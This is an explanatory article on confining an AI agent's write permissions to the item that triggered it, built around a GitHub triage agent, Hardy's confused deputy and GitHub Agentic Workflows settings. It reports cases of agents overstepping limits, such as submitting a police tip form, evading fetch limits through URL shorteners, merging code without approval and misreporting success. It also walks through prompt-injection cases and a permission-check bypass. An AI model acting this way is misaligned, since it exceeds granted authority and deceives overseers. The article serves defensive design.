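# Limiting an AI agent's write permissions to the event that triggered it

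## Standing rights, triggers and the confused deputy

An AI agent here means a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that posts a comment or edits a file. Many agents start automatically when somebody files a bug report, mentions the agent in a chat, sends an email or opens a document. The agent usually has permissions that extend well beyond the item that triggered it. Trigger-scoped authority lets the agent write only to that item, or to further items that a fixed rule derives from it, and the permission lapses when the agent finishes.

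Suppose a public software repository has 3,000 open issues, which are pages for bug reports or requests, each with a title, text, labels and comments. The maintainers have installed a triage agent that reads each new issue, labels it and sometimes posts a reply asking for missing details. When a stranger opens a new issue, which we'll call issue 812, the agent starts within seconds. Its write permission lets it relabel, edit, close or comment on any issue in the repository, open or closed. It needs to change only issue 812, so its permission to change the others is surplus and matters only when something goes wrong.

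A run is one execution of the agent, from the event that starts it to its end. That event is the trigger, here the opening of issue 812, and the issue is the triggering item. The invoker is the person or program whose action caused the trigger, here the stranger. To make changes, the agent sends the platform a token, a string of characters that the platform accepts as proof of an account's or an app's rights. Each token has a permission scope, which is the kinds of object and operation it covers, for instance "write to issues in this repository". The maintainers granted that scope when they installed the agent, perhaps months before issue 812 existed, and it applies whatever the agent is doing. Such permissions are called standing rights. A run's writable set is all the objects it can change, with the operations allowed on each.

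The agent's surplus permissions become dangerous through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose issue 812 contains a plausible crash report followed by a sentence saying that the maintainers want all issues labelled "security" closed today. The model takes in the report and the sentence together. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) traces the weakness to the way user requests, documents and tool results all enter one planning channel with equal standing, so any of them can influence any decision.

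Ambient authority allows that influence to cause changes on the platform. A program has ambient authority when it can act merely because it runs under an account, without specifying which permission it is using or for whom. When the triage agent asks to close issue 40, it does not have to state whether it is acting for the maintainers or for the stranger. The platform checks that the agent's token covers issues in this repository, then closes the issue.

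### Hardy's compiler

This fault is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. Later, the engineers had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used in a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing records in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed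 it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The triage agent does what the compiler did when it passed on the file name. At Tymshare, the name came from the user and the permission came from the engineers, and the operating system checked only that the compiler had permission from somebody. In the repository, the number 40 comes from the stranger's text and the permission comes from the maintainers, and the platform checks only the token. The home files licence corresponds to the repository-wide scope. STAT, the one file for which the engineers issued the licence, corresponds to issue 812, and BILL to any of the other 2,999 issues. The agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because the Tymshare user could choose only where one kind of output went, while injected text can also determine the operation and its content.

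A confused deputy is a program whose authority, granted by one party, can be misused by another. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use. He notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. A triage agent can go wrong the same way. It may be harmless while it only suggests labels in a private log, but the same prompt becomes a hazard once an administrator adds issue-write permission.

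Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and each new one would need a new check. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Anyone who tries to protect the 2,999 issues by listing forbidden cases in the agent's prompt will face the same growing set of rules, with a model applying them instead of explicit logical operators.

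The engineers tried one structural fix, a system call to "switch hats". With it, the compiler could declare that it was opening a file on its invoker's authority, and an attempt to open BILL that way would correctly fail. The engineers soon found that some applications needed more than two hats, and that things other than files also needed protection.

### Naming and permission in one act

Hardy's solution was to have programs open files through capabilities instead of by name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits stated operations on it. The idea comes from mid-1960s designs for shared computers, in which each computation carried a list of capabilities. In such a system, the compiler uses its own capability to STAT to record statistics, and the user gives it a capability to one of the user's own files for the debugging output. The user has no capability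 to BILL and so cannot pass one to the compiler, which means that nobody has to write a check to protect BILL.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why the more common arrangement, the access control list, cannot prevent the confused deputy problem. Most systems give each object a list of the accounts that may use it. A program must then refer to the object by a separate name, which can come from anywhere. The system brings name and permission together only at the moment of access, so a program can use one party's permission on an object that another party chose. If a name always carries its permission with it, a malicious party cannot point the deputy at something that party has no right to use.

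For the triage agent, the difference shows in the tools. A conventional tool has the form `add_label(issue, label)`, and the model fills in the issue number from whatever it has read. A capability-style tool has the form `add_label(label)`, because a trusted component attached issue 812 to the tool when the run began. The stranger can still influence which label the agent picks. There is no longer a slot for the number 40. (Some early desktop systems worked on a similar principle: when a user picked a file in a dialog box, the program gained access to that file.)

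Miller and colleagues also compare what permissions attach to. In practice, access control lists name accounts, because administrators can keep track of accounts but not of every process that starts and stops. Even giving a program its own account does not give each running instance separate authority. The triage agent has this problem, because its runs for issue 812 and issue 813 use the same account on the platform. Permissions can also be too coarse in the objects they cover. The paper's example is POSIX capabilities, a mechanism that, despite its name, offers a fixed set of flags, one of which grants the power to change the owner of any file on the machine. People create and delete files constantly, so no fixed set of flags can single one out. A scope such as "write to issues" has the same limitation. It existed before issue 812 did, and it cannot restrict writes to that issue.

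A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues describe one that holds many keys and tries them all on a locked door until one fits. It can be confused because it has lost track of what each key was for. An ordinary program can keep that link in its code, but an agent keeps it, if at all, in the reasoning of a model that hostile text can sway. Giving an agent 3,000 separate capabilities, one for each issue, would therefore gain little, because the protection comes from holding only a few.

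### The argument, and two old objections

The case for limiting the triage agent to its trigger has five premises:

1. The agent has to read text from people the maintainers do not know.
2. Some of that text will steer the model, whatever filters and instructions the designer adds.
3. A run under hostile control can make any change in its writable set.
4. The job requires changes to the triggering item only.
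5. The platform knows which item that is before the model reads anything.

If all five hold, the designer can cut the worst case from 3,000 issues to one and give up nothing the job needs.

The claim that some hostile text will get through is empirical, and newer models could weaken it, but for now companies that sell agents accept it. *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira*, a guide from Atlassian, which makes the Jira issue tracker, describes filtering for injection attempts and adds that no filter is complete. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, on an attack against Anthropic's coding agent, goes further and says that a model with tools will follow what it reads. That is an overstatement, since models ignore a great deal of hostile text, but the argument requires only that an occasional attempt succeeds. In a public repository, each new issue starts a new run, and opening an issue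 takes little effort. If one attempt in a thousand works, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a thousand has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of at least one success. With repository-wide permission, a single success reaches every issue, whereas trigger-scoped permission limits it to the issue the attacker has just opened, whose text the attacker wrote.

The premise about what the job requires is the easiest to attack. A triage agent that recognises issue 812 as a duplicate may have good reason to add a note to the older issue. To allow that, the writable set must also include the older issue, and somebody has to specify the rule for adding it. The premise about the writable set limits only the changes a run can make directly. A comment on issue 812 is a permitted write, but it can still do harm if it contains confidential information the agent read elsewhere.

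Critics have raised two standard objections to capability systems since the 1980s, and both apply to a permission that a platform issues for a single run. One is that once a program holds a capability, nobody can take it back, not even the creator of the object it refers to. Miller and colleagues grant this, but reply that the giver can arrange for the capability to stop working. For example, if Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she creates two linked forwarders that Bob's requests must pass through. She gives Bob the front one and keeps control of the rear one, which holds the actual reference to Carol. When Alice tells the rear forwarder to drop that reference, Bob still holds the front one, but it no longer reaches Carol. If Bob has passed his access on to Ted, Ted loses access too. The method dates from 1974. It adds a step to each request, but later systems reduced this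 overhead by caching.

An agent platform can do the same with a broker, a trusted component that holds the write credential, checks each write the agent requests and performs those it allows. The broker may hold a token for the whole repository but accept only labels and comments for issue 812 from this run. Deriving a narrower permission from a wider one is called attenuation. When the run ends, the broker stops accepting its requests.

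The other objection is that capabilities spread without control, because whoever holds one can give it away. The best-known version is an argument W. E. Boebert published in 1984. Alice works at a low security level and Bob at a high one, and the rules forbid Bob to write anything at the low level, so that secrets don't leak down. Alice holds a capability to write to a low-level memory segment. She stores that capability in the segment, and Bob reads it and uses it to copy secrets there. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Most capability systems handle the two separately, so permission to read data from a segment doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. In these systems, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds one that lets her reach him, and a designer who wants to keep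 them separate doesn't give her one.

The paper acknowledges an exception to this reply, and the exception covers most agents. Boebert's result still holds when a capability is just a string of bits, unless the designers add some special protection. Tokens on today's web platforms are strings of bits, so an agent that can see its own token can paste it into a comment on issue 812, and anyone who reads the comment can use the token. A narrow, short-lived token limits the damage from such a leak, and a broker that keeps the token out of the model's reach prevents it. So for agents, the objection about revocation has a good answer, but the answer to the objection about sharing depends on where the designer puts the token.

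### Account, session, task and trigger

A designer can attach a limit to the agent's account, a session, a task or the trigger. The table shows what each choice means for the run that issue 812 starts.

| Limit by | What sets the limit | When it ends | What the run can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The rights of the agent's own account, or of the person it acts for | When an administrator changes them | Every issue that account can write to, here at least 3,000 |
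| Session | The lifetime of a sandbox or token | When the session closes | The same issues, for a shorter time |
| Task | A request, from which some component works out the permissions | When the agent has used them or the task is over | Whatever the request calls for |
| Trigger | The item that the event data identify | When the run ends | Issue 812, plus anything a fixed rule adds |

Limits by account are the most familiar because they use the access controls already applied to people. OpenFGA, an authorization system that developers build into their applications, has a guide to this pattern that uses a triage bot as an example. One entry makes the bot a member of a project, which lets it read all the project's issues but not edit them. Another assigns the bot to a single issue, which lets it edit that issue but gives it no access to others. The guide presents these permissions as lasting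 across tasks and recommends adding task-based limits.

Assignment to one issue comes close to a trigger-scoped permission. A trusted component could assign the bot to issue 812 when the issue opens and remove the assignment when the run ends. This works while the agent handles one issue at a time. If issue 813 opens before that run ends, the bot holds both assignments, and text in issue 812 can steer it into editing issue 813, because the permission check applies to the account, which both runs share.

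Many products let the agent act on behalf of a user instead. This is the default in Jira, where, according to Atlassian, the agent can reach only the data, projects and work items that the user can reach. That limit is often broad. Suppose a maintainer of twenty repositories mentions the agent in a comment on issue 812 and asks for a summary. The run now has the maintainer's rights in all twenty, and it still reads the stranger's text. The permission has grown from the issues of one repository to everything the maintainer can change, although the request required only one comment. Hardy also noted that a user who runs a program yields authority to it, which he called the tool of Trojan horses.

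Acting with the invoking user's rights solves part of the confused-deputy problem. If a stranger invokes the agent and the run has only the stranger's rights, a request to close issue 40 fails, just as a request to write to BILL would have failed with only the user's rights. But that run may also be unable to add labels, which was its job. The protection also depends on the invoker being the person who wrote the hostile text. When a maintainer invokes the agent on a stranger's issue, the run has the maintainer's broader rights even though the stranger wrote the text.

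A session limit reduces how long an agent holds its permissions, but not what they cover. A token that expires after an hour still covers 3,000 issues during that hour, which is enough time for an agent to close many of them. One session may also include several unrelated requests, and a permission needed for the first is still available during the last. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's permissions should follow its current task instead of the lifetime of a sandbox or session.

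Task-scoped authority is permission limited to the items a particular request needs, whether or not they appear in the trigger. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in a named repository. The PDFs should influence the spreadsheet cells and perhaps the text of the issue, but not which repository receives it. In their prototype, IntentCap, a language model proposes a short-lived permission to create the issue, and a conventional program checks where each part of the proposal came from. The repository name must trace back to the user's words. If hidden text in a PDF supplies a different repository, the check fails before any issue is created. The permission expires after one use.

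The authors replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing test collections, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. When the checker treated all sources of text as one trusted context, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 percent. The comparison is good evidence that the origin of a destination matters. It is weaker evidence about live attacks, because the events were recorded and the authors left end-to-end attack success and attackers who adapt to the checker for future work.

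IntentCap starts from a trustworthy request, in which the user has selected files and named a destination. Issue 812 has no such request. When a stranger opens an issue, the only request is the stranger's own text, and deriving permissions from it would let an attacker choose them. The maintainers' general instruction to label new issues is trustworthy but does not name an issue. The number of the new issue comes from the platform's event record, which the stranger cannot alter through anything written in the issue. Trigger-scoped authority therefore suits work that starts without a user's request. It is cruder than IntentCap, though, because it ignores the purpose of a task, so it will refuse the useful note on the older duplicate as well as the malicious edit.

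### Overreach without an attacker

Agents also go beyond their task when nobody has planted text to mislead them. In a harmless version of the PDF example, a tool joins all the extracted text into one string, so the agent may mistake a table heading for the repository name and post the issue in the wrong place. That is a parsing accident, but other cases look more like persistence.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups such cases into four categories. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The form was on a police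 tip page. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

The agents took these actions during ordinary tasks. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes the tasks as problems that required the agents to find material online. It adds that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for search and computer use. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

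Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's August post about the first of those break-ins, named recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, as one of two alignment failures. It also observed that agents that cannot complete a task will often look for other ways to do it. The post deals with cybersecurity tests, which reward persistence and ran with safeguards off, so office agents may behave this way less often than the post suggests. The October cases are closer to ordinary work.

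A limit on writes to a repository would not have stopped a model from filling in a form on a police website. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, offers evidence closer to the triage agent. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2 percent of sessions, and of misrepresenting success in about as many. In some of these cases, the agent merged code into a project's main branch without authorization. It had merge rights but no approval to use them, and a run without those rights could not have merged the code. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A catalogue of known incidents cannot show how often they occur, but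 the deception matters for the choice of safeguard, because a designer who relies on the agent's own account of its work may not learn of the overreach.

Atlassian's guide concludes that telling an agent what not to do is no guardrail, because the agent can do it anyway, so the surrounding system has to make the action impossible. Atlassian sells such a system, but the October cases support the point. They also show how complete a limit has to be, because the models got around the fetch tool's limits through a URL shortener. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) lists reused access tokens among the methods. If the triage agent's labelling tool accepts only issue 812 but the agent can read a file containing a repository-wide token, the writable set is still 3,000 issues.

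## Deciding whose event may start a run

The triage agent starts whenever anybody opens an issue. Its designer could instead have let it start only when a maintainer adds a label, or only for people on a list. This choice comes before any decision about what a run may write. It determines who can start a run and, on many platforms, whose permissions the run uses.

It is easy to confuse who caused the event, who wrote the text the agent will read, and who configured the agent by choosing its instructions, tools and permissions. When the stranger opens issue 812, they both cause the event and write the text, but in many ordinary events different people do these two things.

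| Event | Who caused it | Who wrote the text | Who configured the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens issue 812 | The stranger | The stranger | The maintainers |
| A maintainer assigns the agent to issue 812 | The maintainer | The stranger | The maintainers |
| An outsider proposes a code change | The outsider | The outsider | The maintainers, unless the run takes its settings from the outsider's files |
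| A chat bot files an issue for an employee | The bot | The employee, or a customer whom the employee quotes | Whoever set up the automation |

The platform's event record reliably identifies the account that caused the event. GitHub calls this account the actor. Most checks use the actor field because it is available, but it can't show who wrote the text.

People can also trigger an agent without knowing who configured it. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes how to run Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's background coding agent, on a schedule or in response to events. Anyone with permission to change a repository's code (write access) can create an automation. GitHub attributes the resulting code to the creator and bills the creator for each run, whoever caused the event. In August, GitHub added comments as a trigger, and the creator chooses the text that starts a run (*Trigger Copilot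 automations with comments*, 2026). Only the creator can see an automation's settings, so a colleague could start a run by typing a phrase without knowing that it was a command.

### Admitting only people with write access

The simplest rule is to ignore events from anyone who lacks write access. Copilot cloud agent applies this rule to comments, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Automations follow the same rule by default, though an administrator can turn off the setting that enforces it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a research project for running agents inside GitHub's automation service, also uses this rule by default. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that when an issue, a code push or a proposed change triggers a workflow, the software checks the actor's role and cancels the run if the role is too low. The page calls opening a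 workflow to all roles high risk in public repositories.

It makes sense to let only people with write access start a run, because they can already change the code. A run gives them little extra power as long as the agent's permissions don't exceed their own. An attacker would have to take over a trusted account before sending the agent anything. The check also takes little work, because the platform already stores everyone's role.

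The rule doesn't work for the triage agent, though, because most of the issues the agent is meant to sort come from people without write access. The rule suits private repositories better, and when GitHub introduced automations, it offered them only in private and internal repositories.

Write access is also a rough guide to who should be able to start an agent. By default, everyone who has it can start workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs for a repository. In June, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of rules that separate the two permissions. Actor rules list the users, roles and apps that may start workflows, and event rules list the kinds of event that may do so. GitHub checks both before a run begins. Previously, a run followed the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with repository access could rewrite the file to configure the run they were starting.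 A central policy prevents whoever starts a run from also configuring it. Administrators can first try the rules in a mode that records what the rules would have blocked.

Copilot cloud agent also prevents the person who requests a code change from approving it. Otherwise, one employee could have the agent write code and then approve it alone, which would defeat a rule requiring two people.

### Letting anyone trigger it and filtering the text

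Agentic Workflows can also control what the agent reads. Its integrity filter sits in a gateway between the agent and GitHub. When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway assigns each item a trust level and removes those below a minimum before the model sees them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* bases the level on who wrote the item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The GitHub reference page for the filter defines five levels:

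| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes already accepted into the main code, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators, items by recognised bots, and everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items by people with no prior connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Items by users on a block list, which the agent never sees |

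Maintainers can adjust the level of a single item. A block list takes precedence over everything else, followed by a refusal label, which lowers the item to `none`. If neither applies, a list of trusted users or an approval label can raise an item below `approved` to that level. An optional setting lets trusted members endorse an item with a thumbs-up or a heart.

Public repositories have a default minimum of `approved`. The stranger's issue 812 is at `none`, so the gateway withholds it from the agent that is supposed to sort it. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends lowering the minimum to `unapproved` for triage and says the triage workflow will then see all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. That is wrong by the guide's own definitions, because people with no prior relationship to the project are still below `unapproved`. To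 read issue 812, the agent needs a minimum of `none`, which the guide reserves for spam detection and analytics that make no direct changes.

So the filter can't protect the triage agent from the one text it has to read. The guide partly acknowledges this when it says that a lower minimum is safe because the workflow can make only the kinds of change its author declared in advance. The triage agent can therefore read everything but change very little. Filtering is more useful for the next agent, which writes code and reads only what maintainers have written or endorsed.

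That division of labour depends on who can endorse. The filter checks the standing of a person who reacts, but the documented rule for approval labels requires only that the label be present. If the triage agent can apply any label, a stranger's text could steer it into marking issue 812 "safe-for-agent", and the code-writing agent would then accept the issue as approved. Trigger-scoped permission wouldn't prevent this, because the label goes on the item that triggered the run. The designer has to exclude approval labels from those the triage agent may apply.

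The filter also works only on content that passes through the gateway, and a workflow's author can bypass it by copying the issue's text from the event record straight into the prompt. GitHub supplies a sanitised version of the text for this, which disables user mentions, removes control characters and allows links only to trusted domains, but leaves a persuasive sentence in plain English intact. In private repositories, GitHub applies no filter by default, which treats everyone who can post there as trusted.

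With an open trigger, every new issue uses computing time, even if no attack succeeds. The guide's example caps each user at five runs in a set period. The cap also limits how many attempts an attacker can make from one account, though someone with many accounts can make more.

### Changes that come from forks

A fork is a copy of a repository, held under another account. Outsiders usually contribute to open-source software by changing the code in a fork and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the change. A pull request gives an outsider more influence than an issue does, because the outsider controls whole files, possibly including the instructions that an agent reads when it starts.

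Agentic Workflows doesn't run on pull requests from forks unless the maintainers allow it. GitHub's *Fork Support* explains that the software compares the ID of the repository holding the proposed change with that of the repository receiving it. Because it compares IDs instead of names, renaming a repository doesn't affect the check. Maintainers can admit forks from a named repository or organisation, and GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes an option to admit them by the author's relationship to the project. If somebody copies the whole repository, the agents in the copy stay switched off.

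The comparison's result is hard to fake, but it shows only where the code is stored. If a maintainer copies a stranger's patch into a branch of the main repository, the patch passes the check even though a stranger wrote it. The block also denies an open-source project the agent's help with changes from people it doesn't know, which may be where it wants that help most. For such cases, GitHub's *Triggers* describes a manual gate that holds a run until a reviewer approves it, though the reviewer then becomes responsible for text they may have only skimmed.

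### Tokens cut from the invoker's rights

A rule about who may start a run doesn't settle what the run can do. One design creates a new token for each run out of the invoker's own rights and deletes it when the run ends. The token covers only what both the invoker and the agent's configuration permit:

run's rights = invoker's rights ∩ agent's configured permissions

Suppose a maintainer of twenty repositories asks for a summary of issue 812, and the administrator has configured the agent to comment on issues in that issue's repository. The token then allows comments on all 3,000 issues in that repository and nothing in the other nineteen. Adding the triggering item to the intersection limits comments to issue 812.

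Because the run has only its invoker's rights, a stranger can't use the agent to close issue 40. Deleting the token disables any copy that has leaked into a log or a comment. The token should also expire on its own, since a run that crashes may never delete it. Neither measure stops someone from copying the token and using it during the run.

The formula also prevents the triage agent from adding labels when a stranger starts it, so the right to label must come from the maintainers who configured the agent. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent needs authority from two parties. A designer can let it label under the maintainers' authority, confine that authority to issue 812, and limit its other actions to those the stranger may take. An agent that works only on request will often need only the invoker's rights.

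### A check that admitted every bot

Claude Code Action is Anthropic's software for running its coding agent in GitHub workflows. By default, only users with write access could start it. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reported in January that outsiders could get past this check.

The fault was an exception for automated accounts. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on the platform, and its account name ends in "[bot]". The permission check let through any actor whose name had that ending, without looking up its rights. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public repository, so the ending doesn't show who installed the app. The exception was based on the mistaken assumption that an app appearing in a repository must have been installed, and therefore trusted, by that repository's administrators.

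The software's mode that responds when somebody mentions Claude also checked that the actor was a person, but the mode that runs a preset prompt did not. An attacker who managed to start a run could try to steer the agent with the issue's text and obtain credentials with write access to the code. Anthropic's own repository for the software ran a similar workflow, so a successful attack there could have spread to every project that used the software.

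Anthropic fixed the check four days after the report by refusing apps by default. It rated the reported vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS severity scale, and version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Maintainers who need a particular bot can still make an exception, but it should name the bot, because a wildcard on a public repository lets in every app again.

RyotaK also found a problem that didn't depend on a flaw in the check. Anthropic's example triage workflow deliberately let anybody start the agent and gave it permission to write to issues. RyotaK considered that permission too broad for untrusted users, contrary to Anthropic's documentation, because it lets the holder edit or delete any issue in the repository. An attacker who extracted the token could rewrite a maintainer's issue just before a second, more powerful agent read it. The second agent would read the attacker's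 text after confirming that the actor was a maintainer. In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent.

This is the best practical case so far for tying writes to the trigger. If the first agent had been allowed to write only to the attacker's own issue, the attacker could not have altered anyone else's, and would have had to wait for a maintainer to call the second agent on the attacker's issue. Anthropic responded by ignoring text edited after the trigger, but Jha later found a way for a lower-ranked collaborator to move that cutoff (*How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*).

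### Assigned issues, relayed requests and shared threads

Suppose a maintainer assigns the agent to issue 812, which the stranger wrote. In a post on its security principles for agents, GitHub asks who gave the directive in this situation. For Copilot cloud agent, the commits name the developer who assigned the task as co-author, which makes that developer answerable for the work. That seems right, since the maintainer chose to start the run. The run can reasonably use the maintainer's rights, limited to what the agent's configuration allows and to this issue. But the maintainer only asked the agent to work on the problem, and may have read only the title, so the stranger's text should still count as untrusted.

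The integrity filter handles this case awkwardly. Assigning an issue doesn't raise its trust level, so under the default minimum an agent would start on the maintainer's authority but couldn't read the issue it was assigned. To make it readable, the maintainer also has to endorse it with a label or a reaction. The extra step is annoying, and busy maintainers may start doing it without looking, but it separates the decision to run the agent from the decision to trust the text.

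Relayed requests are harder to check because the actor is a program. Cursor's *Automations*, a competing product, starts agents in response to events from GitHub, Slack and other services, which companies often connect with bots. Suppose an employee asks a chat bot to file a customer's complaint as an issue. The customer wrote the text and the employee made the request, but a check on the actor succeeds because the bot has write access. Refusing all bots would block the employee's request, while trusting this one would treat the customer's text as if it came from someone with write access.

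A better rule is to give the run the rights of the person behind the request, provided the bot can prove who that is. The proof has to be in a field that the requester can't write, such as a signed user ID, because anyone can type a name in a message. Without such proof, the designer should treat the request as a stranger's. Even a well-known bot's requests can include text written by outsiders. Dependabot, which proposes updates to the software a project relies on, copies release notes from outside projects into its pull requests, and the integrity filter rates those pull requests `approved`.

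Some runs can't be traced to a person. In a chain of workflows, GitHub may record its own automation account as the actor, and the chain may have started with a nightly job. Agentic Workflows skips the role check for scheduled runs and for runs started by another workflow. For the latter, it checks that the earlier workflow ran in the same repository and not in a fork. A stranger could still have started that earlier workflow by opening an issue. A run with no identifiable invoker can use only the rights its configurer gave it, which is a reason to limit those rights.

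Shared threads combine these difficulties. By the time a maintainer mentions the agent under issue 812, the page may have comments from the stranger, two contributors and another maintainer. GitHub says Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access, which settles who may instruct it, but what the agent should read is less clear. Agentic Workflows rates each comment according to who wrote it and can filter comments out, so the agent may receive a conversation with gaps. If the maintainer writes "do what she suggests above" and the filter has removed the suggestion, the agent has to stop or guess.

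The designer could instead let the agent read the whole thread and give the run only the rights that every participant has. No participant could then use the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves. But a single comment from a stranger would reduce the run to a stranger's rights, so anybody could disable the agent by commenting. Using the invoking maintainer's rights avoids that problem, but lets everyone else in the thread influence what the run does. For most teams, using the maintainer's rights is more workable, as long as the run can write only to the thread in which the maintainer called it.

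## Working out what the run may write

Combining the invoker's rights with the agent's configuration still left a maintainer's run able to comment on all 3,000 issues in the repository. The full scope rule adds the event:

writable set = what the installation allows ∩ what the invoker may do ∩ what the event names

Each term is a set of pairs of an operation and an object, such as "close, issue 40". The triage agent's installation allows four operations (relabel, edit, close and comment) on 3,000 open issues, which makes 12,000 pairs. The event names only issue 812, which leaves four pairs. The stranger who opened that issue may comment on it, edit it and close it, but may not relabel it, so three pairs remain.

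Those three permissions are the wrong ones, because the agent can still edit and close, which it doesn't need to do, but can no longer label, a right that has to come from the maintainers. The middle term therefore becomes the invoker's rights plus any rights the maintainers lend the agent.

To remove editing and closing, the designer lists the operations allowed on each object. For issue 812 the list is "comment" and "add label", two of the original 12,000 pairs. The designer also limits how many times the run may use each operation. Otherwise a run could post a thousand permitted comments on issue 812. One comment and three labels are enough for triage.

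GitHub Agentic Workflows has settings for most of this. A workflow's author lists the operations a run may request, and a separate job with write permission carries them out. GitHub's *IssueOps* includes a triage example that allows two comments and no other writes. The accompanying diagram shows the agent adding labels as well, but a run with that configuration couldn't add them.

The software handles the invoker's rights differently from the formula. It checks the invoker's role before the run starts, then writes with the workflow's own token. If the triage workflow admits a stranger, the stranger's run can therefore add a label, as the maintainers intend. If the maintainers have also enabled closing, only the formula's event term prevents that run from closing other people's issues.

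### The `target` setting

In Agentic Workflows, the event's term is a setting called `target`, which the author chooses separately for each operation. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the current reference, describes three kinds of value:

- `"triggering"`, the default, means the item in which the event happened.
- A number means that item, whatever started the run. This suits an agent that posts all its results on one tracking issue.
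- `"*"` means any item, and the agent chooses one by putting its number in the request.

The agent may also supply a number when the target is `"triggering"` or fixed, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* requires the job that performs the write to ignore it. The job instead takes the number from the event record under `"triggering"` and from the configuration under a fixed target. It must apply this rule when it writes, whatever the prompt or the tool's description has told the agent.

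The job ignores any issue number the agent supplies and writes to the triggering issue instead of refusing the request. If hostile text in issue 812 persuades the agent to label issue 40 "wontfix", the job puts the label on issue 812. Issue 40 is safe, and the attacker has mislabelled their own issue. But if the agent tries to tell the people following issue 40 about a duplicate, the job posts that message on issue 812 too, where it may make no sense. A refusal would at least leave a record that the agent had tried to write elsewhere. The job can refuse a request to hide a comment, because the request identifies a particular comment. It looks up which item the comment belongs to and rejects the request if that item isn't the triggering one.

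`"triggering"` works only if the event includes an item of the right kind. A run triggered by the opening of issue 812 has no pull request to push to, and a scheduled run has no item at all. For links between issues, GitHub states that the default then fails even if the agent supplies a number. The specification's rule for comments and labels should have the same result, since the job ignores the agent's number and has no other number to use. Failing is the right behaviour because, if the job fell back on the agent's number, every run without an item would behave as though the author had chosen `"*"`.

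An author who chooses `"*"` can narrow it by requiring the item to have certain labels or a certain title prefix. In a public repository the label is the better filter, because a stranger can type any title but usually can't add labels. The label filter fails if the agent can add the required label itself. A hijacked run could label issue 40 "automated" and then close it under a rule that allows it to close issues with that label.

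Agentic Workflows can also write to other companies' issue trackers, and the protection varies by tracker. For Linear, the configuration sets which issue the agent can comment on, and the agent's comment tool accepts only the text, like the capability-style tool in the first section. For Azure DevOps, the target can also be a list of items or one area of a project. For Jira, the agent supplies the issue key, and the only documented options for each operation are a count and a preview mode. An agent started by issue 812 could therefore comment on any Jira issue its credential covers, even if its GitHub writes are limited to issue 812.

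### How many times

The reference gives a default count for each operation. These are the main ones for issues and pull requests:

| Operation | Default count per run | Default target |
|---|---|---|
| Post a comment | 1 | Triggering item |
| Add labels | 5 requests of up to 10 labels each | Triggering item |
| Remove labels | 3 | Triggering item |
| Hide a comment | 5 | Comments on the triggering item |
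| Edit an issue's title, text or status | 1 | Triggering issue |
| Close an issue | 1 | Triggering issue |
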